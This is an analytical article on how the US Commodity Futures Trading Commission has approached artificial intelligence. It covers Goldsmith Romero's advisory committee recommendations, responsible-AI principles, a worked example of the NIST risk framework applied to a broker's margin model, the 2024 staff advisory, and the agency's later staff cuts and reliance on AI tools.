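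In July 2025, after Goldsmith Romero had left, Johnson again said that AI fraud may warrant heavier penalties, according to Orrick's *CFTC Commissioner discusses AI in financial services* (2025), and repeated her call for the task force. She also described the MTI case as proof that the agency could tackle AI-related fraud with its existing tools, according to FindKnowDo's *CFTC Commissioner Urges Stronger AI Oversight in Financial Services*. That rather weakens the argument for new penalties, at least for AI washing.

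Their proposals are compatible. Goldsmith Romero's were meant to help investigators find fraud and customers avoid it, and Johnson's would increase the penalties for those caught committing it.

### AI inside the CFTC

Goldsmith Romero first made her case for the CFTC's use of AI in her July 2023 statement to the committee. As a former enforcement lawyer, she immediately thought of surveillance and data analysis. She also saw a benefit in keeping human judgment in that work, and said the CFTC's use of AI raised the same issues of responsibility as a firm's. Under her definition of responsible AI, people should be able to understand and audit what a system does. So if a model helped choose whom the CFTC investigated, the agency should be able to explain the model's role.

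A simple example shows why human review matters. Suppose software screens a million orders, of which 100 are abusive. It catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the honest orders. Staff then have 10,089 flagged orders to examine, and fewer than one in a hundred is abusive. The software has cut the number of orders to examine by about 99%. But an agency would mostly accuse innocent traders if it acted on the flags alone, and would leave most of the flagged orders unexamined if it had too few investigators.

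The CFTC employs surveillance analysts, forensic economists and trading investigators for this work. Johnson said in 2024 that the agency had moved much of its data to cloud-based systems, which would let it store and analyze more at lower cost.

On 1 May 2024, the day before AI Day, CFTC chairman Rostin Behnam named Ted Kaouk the agency's first Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer. Kaouk had joined the previous December as chief data officer, and his full title became Chief Data & Artificial Intelligence Officer (CFTC, 2024). When Goldsmith Romero welcomed him to AI Day, she called him the "Chief AI Risk Officer". This was probably a slip, because the CFTC's announcement described his job as developing the agency's data and AI strategy and did not mention risk. That August, Kaouk told FedScoop that he wanted wrongdoers to know the CFTC would catch and punish them.

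The CFTC also began to write rules for its own use of AI. It reported in its September 2024 compliance plan that it was testing generative AI tools and preparing a list of the models and uses it would allow staff. The agency produced the plan and a public inventory of its AI uses because of a White House budget office memorandum on AI in federal agencies, not in response to Goldsmith Romero's committee. In December, *Statement of Chairman Rostin Behnam on the Staff Advisory* (Behnam, 2024) described the CFTC's first agency-wide AI strategy, which was intended to train staff and make limited resources go further.

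The fifth recommendation in the committee's May 2024 report concerned the CFTC's own expertise. In her Brookings talk a year later, Goldsmith Romero recalled the advice as "Get your capacity up internally at the CFTC." (The transcript's cover dates the talk to 1 March 2023, but MeriTalk covered it as her farewell address of 27 May 2025.) The experts had told her they did not want to "step on the evolution of AI". They wanted the CFTC to apply its existing rules, learn more, talk to the firms it regulated, and consider new requirements only on governance and best practices.

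Her last public remarks on AI as a commissioner were fairly optimistic. She thought AI in finance was "about to explode", and meant it "in a good way". She had also been preparing to deal with technology, bank capital and mergers at the FDIC.

### Fewer staff and more software

The CFTC was losing staff when she gave that advice. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, said in a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) that staff had fallen 25% since January 2025. Representative Angie Craig, a Minnesota Democrat, put the fall at 20% since the end of fiscal 2024. At the end of 2025 the agency had 21% fewer people than its average over the previous ten years, according to NPR's *As crypto and prediction markets expand, their regulator shrinks* (2026).

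Enforcement fell much further, from 58 actions in fiscal 2024 to 11 in the twelve months after the change of administration, according to Warren's letter. Money recovered fell from more than $17.1 billion to less than $1 billion, but the number of actions is a better measure of enforcement because one huge case can dominate a year's total.

Michael Selig, the CFTC's chairman and by then its only commissioner, told a House committee in April 2026 that the agency was "running more efficiently and effectively than ever before". He partly credited AI, automation and new surveillance systems, according to FedScoop's *AI helping downsized CFTC run smoother than ever, chairman claims*. But the agency's recently updated inventory listed only three uses of AI. When a member asked for details, Selig mentioned Microsoft office software that would let staff "start incorporating AI into their workflows",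 which suggests that much of the benefit was still to come.

The CFTC has since said that it is building tools to check registration applications for missing information and to review swaps data, according to Traders Union, and that it is training staff to use Microsoft's Copilot assistant. In October 2026 Selig told a Washington audience that the agency was building AI to police markets, Law360 reported in *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets*.

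The CFTC's budget request for fiscal 2027 also includes a larger increase for data and AI than for enforcement. The agency asked for $410 million, up 12%, and 650 full-time staff, an increase of 14, according to Roll Call's *CFTC bucks trend, seeks more money from Congress and proposes fees* (2026). The division that handles data and AI would get $11 million more. Enforcement would get $6 million more and three more people, according to *Reed Presses CFTC Chair on Lack of Enforcement Action* (2026), from Senator Reed's office.

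Better software could make up for some of the lost staff, but it would not reverse a decision to bring fewer cases. Joe Konizeski, an enforcement lawyer who was forced out in 2025 after 26 years at the agency, told NPR that Caroline Pham, then acting chair, had ordered staff to close their crypto cases. He blamed a staff shortage for the dismissal of another case, against a foreign exchange company accused of defrauding its users of millions. Pham did not respond when NPR asked whether she had favored the crypto industry.

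The CFTC told NPR in October that it was on track to hire about 100 people by the end of 2026, and its headcount had begun to rise slightly. At Warren's request, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, planned to begin an investigation in December. NPR described the investigation as narrowly focused on the staff cuts, so it may not show how much of the lost work AI has replaced.

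## Rules for firms that use AI

Goldsmith Romero thought a firm using AI should be able to show who decided to use it, how the firm checked it and who is responsible if it causes harm. She wanted regulators to consider requiring this and looked to the voluntary framework from NIST, the government's standards institute, for the details. Her committee backed the idea in May 2024 and mentioned a possible rule. That December, CFTC staff reminded firms that existing rules applied to AI.

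### Responsible AI

Goldsmith Romero called well-run AI "responsible AI". She first defined it in March 2023, when she read out a definition written by ChatGPT. Under that definition, responsible AI makes finance more efficient, accurate and transparent, and firms design and deploy it in the interests of everyone involved. People can understand and audit its decisions, its training data are diverse and unbiased, and firms guard against fraud, breaches of privacy and deeper inequality.

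Some of this wording recurs in her later statements. In January 2024 Goldsmith Romero said technology could transform markets "if designed and deployed responsibly", and both lists of principles she gave later that year included transparency and explainability. This is probably weak evidence that ChatGPT influenced her, because writers on AI ethics had used these terms for years and ChatGPT learned from such writing. ChatGPT's definition also included the ability to audit AI but left out what became her main demand, that someone be accountable for it.

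Her own list changed over time. On AI Day in May 2024, Goldsmith Romero named fairness, transparency, explainability, safety and security. The report that the CFTC committee adopted that afternoon has a slightly different five, which it credits to an IBM web page, and she used those in December:

- Fairness: the AI does not make discriminatory decisions or recommendations.
- Robustness: attackers cannot easily damage its performance.
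- Transparency: developers share how they designed, built and tested it.
- Explainability: it can give users and regulators the reasons for an output.
- Privacy: it protects users' personal information.

The committee's five properties do not include accuracy. The committee defined robustness as resistance to attack, so a model could have all five properties and still set every customer's margin too low. NIST's list is better for a financial regulator because its seven attributes include validity and reliability, as well as accountability.

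### Who answers for the system

In her January 2024 statement, Goldsmith Romero said regulators should consider how to hold accountable "the humans and organizations" that design and deploy AI. She argued that governance requirements could stop someone from "blindly deploying a tool or model" that then causes harm. She also wanted people to be able to spot bad outcomes early, which they cannot do with a black box.

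Goldsmith Romero did not say which humans. Johnson (2024), in *Commissioner Kristin N. Johnson Statement on the CFTC RFC on AI*, quoted a more exact version from IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators. A firm's senior management would designate a suitably senior person with the relevant skills to approve a system before its first use and before any substantial update. This is close to the yearly certification that Goldsmith Romero wanted from bank executives in 2016, except that those executives would have vouched for the absence of crime instead of for a system.

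The law can already hold the firm responsible. When an Air Canada chatbot misinformed a customer about a discount, a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Making a named executive accountable for an AI system would give somebody inside the firm another reason to question it closely before it goes live. Otherwise the trading desk can say that the risk team approved the model, and the risk team can say that the supplier tested it.

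But a sign-off rule would do much good only if the person signing had the information to judge the system and the power to reject it. The committee noted that people who oversee AI are unreliable in practice, because they may lack the competence, have bad incentives or get bored. A small broker may also be unable to make a large technology company explain its product.

In the same statement, Goldsmith Romero asked the AI subcommittee to consider recommending that the CFTC "impose best practices for AI, such as NIST's RMF [risk management framework]" on the firms it regulates. This would have made at least some of the voluntary framework compulsory.

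Goldsmith Romero's cybersecurity proposal was a precedent for rules on AI. It covered the cyber risks that swap dealers and brokers take on from outside suppliers. She said the proposal was informed by a ransomware attack on ION Markets, an industry supplier, that disrupted derivatives trading in early 2023. AI raises much the same problem when a firm runs an important part of its business on a model from a company that the CFTC does not supervise.

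### How the NIST framework works

NIST published its AI risk management framework in January 2023, as Congress had instructed. According to the CFTC minutes, Elham Tabassi of NIST told the committee that the framework has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A broker that buys an AI model to decide how much margin each customer must post could use the framework to manage the model's risks.

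Governance starts before the broker uses the model, when it decides who can approve the model, who can turn it off and what training those people need. Salespeople like low margins because they attract customers, so the person who approves the model should not depend on sales.

To map the risks, the broker writes down what the model decides, what data it uses and who loses money if it is wrong. If the model uses news stories, someone could plant a false one to influence its decisions. The broker also needs to know whether the supplier can change the model without telling anyone.

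The broker then tests the model on past data. Suppose the margin should cover a customer's loss on 99 days out of 100. Over 500 trading days, the model should fall short on about five. If it falls short on 14, bad luck is a poor explanation, because a model with a true failure rate of 1% would fall short on 14 or more days in only about one in 1,500 such tests, assuming each day's result is independent of the others. The broker should also look at when the failures happened, because margin that is ample in quiet weeks but too low in a crash is of little use. And it should compare customers to check for bias, such as the committee's example of a system that consistently calculated higher margins for minority-owned firms.

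To manage the risk, the broker acts on these results. It might reject the model, add a fixed amount to every margin, limit how far margins can move in a day, or keep a simpler formula ready as a replacement. If the model sets the margin at $6,000 a contract and a customer with 200 contracts loses $9,000 on each, the customer owes $600,000 more than the margin covers, and the broker has to pay it if the customer cannot.

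NIST does not tell the broker whether 99% is the right target or how many failures are too many. A broker could work through all four functions carefully and still take too much risk. The framework is better at showing who made a decision, and on what evidence, than at ensuring the decision is good. That suits Goldsmith Romero's aim, but the CFTC would still need its margin and capital rules.

### What the committee recommended

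Thirteen subcommittee members wrote the May 2024 report, including academics, crypto executives, a stock trader and a Treasury official. They sorted the uses of AI into trading, customer service, risk management, compliance and back-office work. Many of these uses are routine, such as drafting marketing material, checking a new customer's identity or reconciling trades, but they can still go wrong. A chatbot can invent a fact and mislead a customer. A system that screens payments for money laundering may leave no record of why it let one through. The list is a guide to where the CFTC should look, since it mixes hypothetical uses with actual ones.

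The committee named two risks that existing rules might not clearly cover: bias hidden in training data, and dependence on AI companies outside the CFTC's jurisdiction. It advised against the simplest remedy, "at least initially", which would be to add both to the list of risks that firms' risk management programs must consider. It preferred standards for how each firm governs its AI.

One reason it gave was that managing AI well takes people from trading, technology, compliance and risk, and the more say the trading side has, the harder it is to keep the risk managers independent. Another was that firms would have to decide where to require human review and how to deal with suppliers much larger than themselves, and the answers would differ from firm to firm.

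These are good reasons not to prescribe a method, but weaker reasons not to name the risks. The CFTC's Regulation 1.11 already requires brokers to consider "technological" risk and leaves the details to them. A line about dependence on AI suppliers could have worked the same way and would have given CFTC examiners something specific to ask about.

The committee made five recommendations. In her speech of 10 December 2024 to another CFTC advisory committee, Goldsmith Romero summarised them differently in places:

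| The committee, May 2024 | Goldsmith Romero, December 2024 |
|---|---|
| Hold a public roundtable, and have staff ask registered entities how they use AI | Dialogue and outreach with registered entities; no mention of a public roundtable |
| Consider an AI risk management framework for the sector that follows NIST's; a proposed rule is a possible outcome | Consider NIST's AI framework much as the CFTC uses NIST's cybersecurity framework; no mention of a proposed rule |
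| List the existing rules that apply to AI and look for gaps; staff guidance or new rules could follow | The same list and search for gaps; rules "may need to be clarified or amended" |
| Align AI policies with the SEC, the Treasury and other agencies | Align any CFTC policies with other federal agencies |
| Join discussions of AI at home and abroad, build expertise and seek extra budget where possible | Continue the dialogue and develop expertise; no mention of budget |

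She called the recommendations "high-level principles rather than prescriptive". The findings also changed slightly. In May the committee warned that AI could erode public trust "without appropriate industry engagement and relevant guardrails". In December she wrote of "consideration of relevant guardrails". With this change and the softer wording on rules for data governance, she asked less of the CFTC in December than the committee had in May.

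In May, the law firm Mintz (2024) read the report as a call for rulemaking that would codify parts of NIST's framework. In June, *Responsible AI use in global financial markets* (2024), a commentary from Brookings, the institution of co-chair Nicol Turner Lee, described a roundtable to encourage firms to adopt the framework and did not mention a rule. The report supports either reading, because the committee asked the CFTC only to "consider" a framework but listed a proposed rule as a possible result.

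One change may instead suggest binding rules. Goldsmith Romero compared the AI framework to the one the CFTC uses "for its cyber requirements", and requirements are binding. She also reported that firms had told her the five properties mattered but might be difficult to put into practice.

### What the CFTC told firms

The CFTC's staff were working on AI separately, through a task force that chairman Rostin Behnam had set up in 2023. On 25 January 2024, 17 days after Goldsmith Romero's request to the subcommittee, the staff asked for public comment. Their request had 20 questions in two parts, the first on how firms use AI and the second on the risks, according to Kulkin, Mitchell and colleagues (2024) in *CFTC Issues Request for Comment on Uses of AI*. One question was how to define AI and distinguish it from older automated trading.

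Behnam said the answers would help the CFTC judge "the need for future regulation, guidance or other Commission action", according to Steptoe's *CFTC Staff Issues Request for Comment on Artificial Intelligence Uses and Risks*. The CFTC received 26 responses, few for markets this large. They were due by 24 April (CFTC, 2024), eight days before the committee adopted its report, so the committee had little time to learn from them.

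On 5 December 2024 four CFTC divisions issued a staff advisory on the use of AI. It created no new compliance obligations, according to K&L Gates' *CFTC Staff Takes a Measured First Step in Artificial Intelligence*. Willkie's *CFTC Staff Advisory on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that staff told firms to assess the risks of using AI and to update their policies and controls where appropriate. Staff also reminded firms of any existing duty to give notice before major changes to automated systems, and said that AI might come up in examinations. Morrison Foerster's *CFTC Staff Issues Advisory on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) cautioned that the advisory was neither a compliance checklist nor a substitute for a firm's own risk assessment.

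For the broker with the margin model, this meant checking the model against rules that already applied and being ready for an examiner's questions. The broker had no new duty to follow NIST's four functions or to name the person who approved the model.

Behnam called the advisory "a measured first step" and said staff would watch for risks that might merit new policy. In *Statement of Commissioner Kristin N. Johnson on Future-Proofing Financial Markets*, Johnson (2024) supported the advisory but thought the agency could do more immediately. She wanted a task force on AI fraud, more information from firms about the AI they use, and the heavier penalties she had long favored.

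*Use of Artificial Intelligence in CFTC-Regulated Markets* (Gilman, 2025) mentions only those two statements. Goldsmith Romero does not appear to have commented publicly on the advisory or the January request. Her speech of 10 December, five days after the advisory, dealt with AI at length, but her prepared text does not mention the advisory. She did say that the CFTC was "proceeding with implementing some of these recommendations", without saying which.

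### Whether AI needs its own rules

Behnam described the CFTC's approach as technology-neutral, meaning that a rule applies the same way whatever tools a firm uses. Commissioner Summer Mersinger defended this approach on AI Day, saying that if the agency regulated a technology instead of its results, its rules would not keep up with technical advances, according to the CFTC transcript. The margin example supports her argument, because the broker's $600,000 gap is the same whether the bad number came from a neural network or a spreadsheet, and a rule about adequate margin applies to both.

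A rule about AI would also need to define AI. According to slides in the CFTC's *AI Day* (2024), Kirsten Wegner of Modern Markets Initiative told the committee that some people claim to be using AI when they are using simple regression, a statistical method much older than modern AI. If using AI carried extra duties, firms would have a reason to call their AI something else.

Rules can also block useful automation. In his slides, Wegner credits automated trading with cutting investors' average trading costs by more than half in a decade. He also cites the group's own 2022 study, which found that automation raises the return on a retirement account by 30% over 30 years. If that means a final balance 30% larger, automation would have to add almost 0.9 percentage points a year, which seems like a lot for savers who trade rarely. The fall in trading costs is easier to believe, and a badly designed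 rule could reverse some of it. Goldsmith Romero's committee also noted that a human reviewer might stop a profitable trade just because they didn't understand the reasoning behind it, and that human review takes time and money.

Technology-neutral rules are weak where AI differs from the older technology people had in mind when they wrote them. A ban that depends on intent formally treats every tool alike, but it works poorly on software that learned to manipulate a market by itself. Commissioner Caroline Pham considered model risk management, the routine checking of the models a firm relies on, key to governing AI. Such checks would catch the faulty margin model but do less about many firms' dependence on the same supplier.

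Goldsmith Romero agreed with her colleagues that existing law applied to AI, and she wanted to close any gaps in it. She also defended principles-based regulation, and her committee wanted any AI framework to be principles-based "without sacrificing rigor". She and her colleagues disagreed mainly over whether AI was different enough to need its own governance standard. The margin example suggests that such a standard would add most where a firm cannot see inside a supplier's model, and little where ordinary testing already reveals the problem.

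### What became of the proposals

By the end of 2024 the CFTC had taken steps that matched several of the recommendations, though it is hard to credit the committee for them. Behnam's task force had consulted market participants and AI suppliers, which resembles the outreach in the first recommendation. The advisory was the kind of staff guidance mentioned in the third recommendation, but Behnam attributed it to his task force and the public comments and did not mention the committee. The agency was training staff, as the fifth recommendation urged, but it had appointed its chief AI officer the day before the committee adopted the report.

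Treasury officials had suggested tailoring NIST's framework to financial services and agreeing on a common vocabulary for AI. Goldsmith Romero said she understood that the Treasury's work "dovetails" with several of the recommendations. That is not surprising, since Todd Conklin, who presented the Treasury's ideas on AI Day, had also helped write the committee's report.

Goldsmith Romero's committee had urged the CFTC to support the White House's work on AI, but on 20 January 2025 President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on the subject. NIST's framework predated that order by nine months and did not depend on it. By the spring of 2026, Selig was the CFTC's only commissioner and had relaunched the committee under a new name.

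With only one commissioner, the CFTC can adopt a rule on AI governance with a single vote, but no other commissioner can sponsor one. CFTC staff can withdraw the advisory without a vote, but firms would still have the duties it describes, because those come from the Commodity Exchange Act and the CFTC's regulations. The cyber resilience rule was still a proposal when Goldsmith Romero left, and proposals are not binding.
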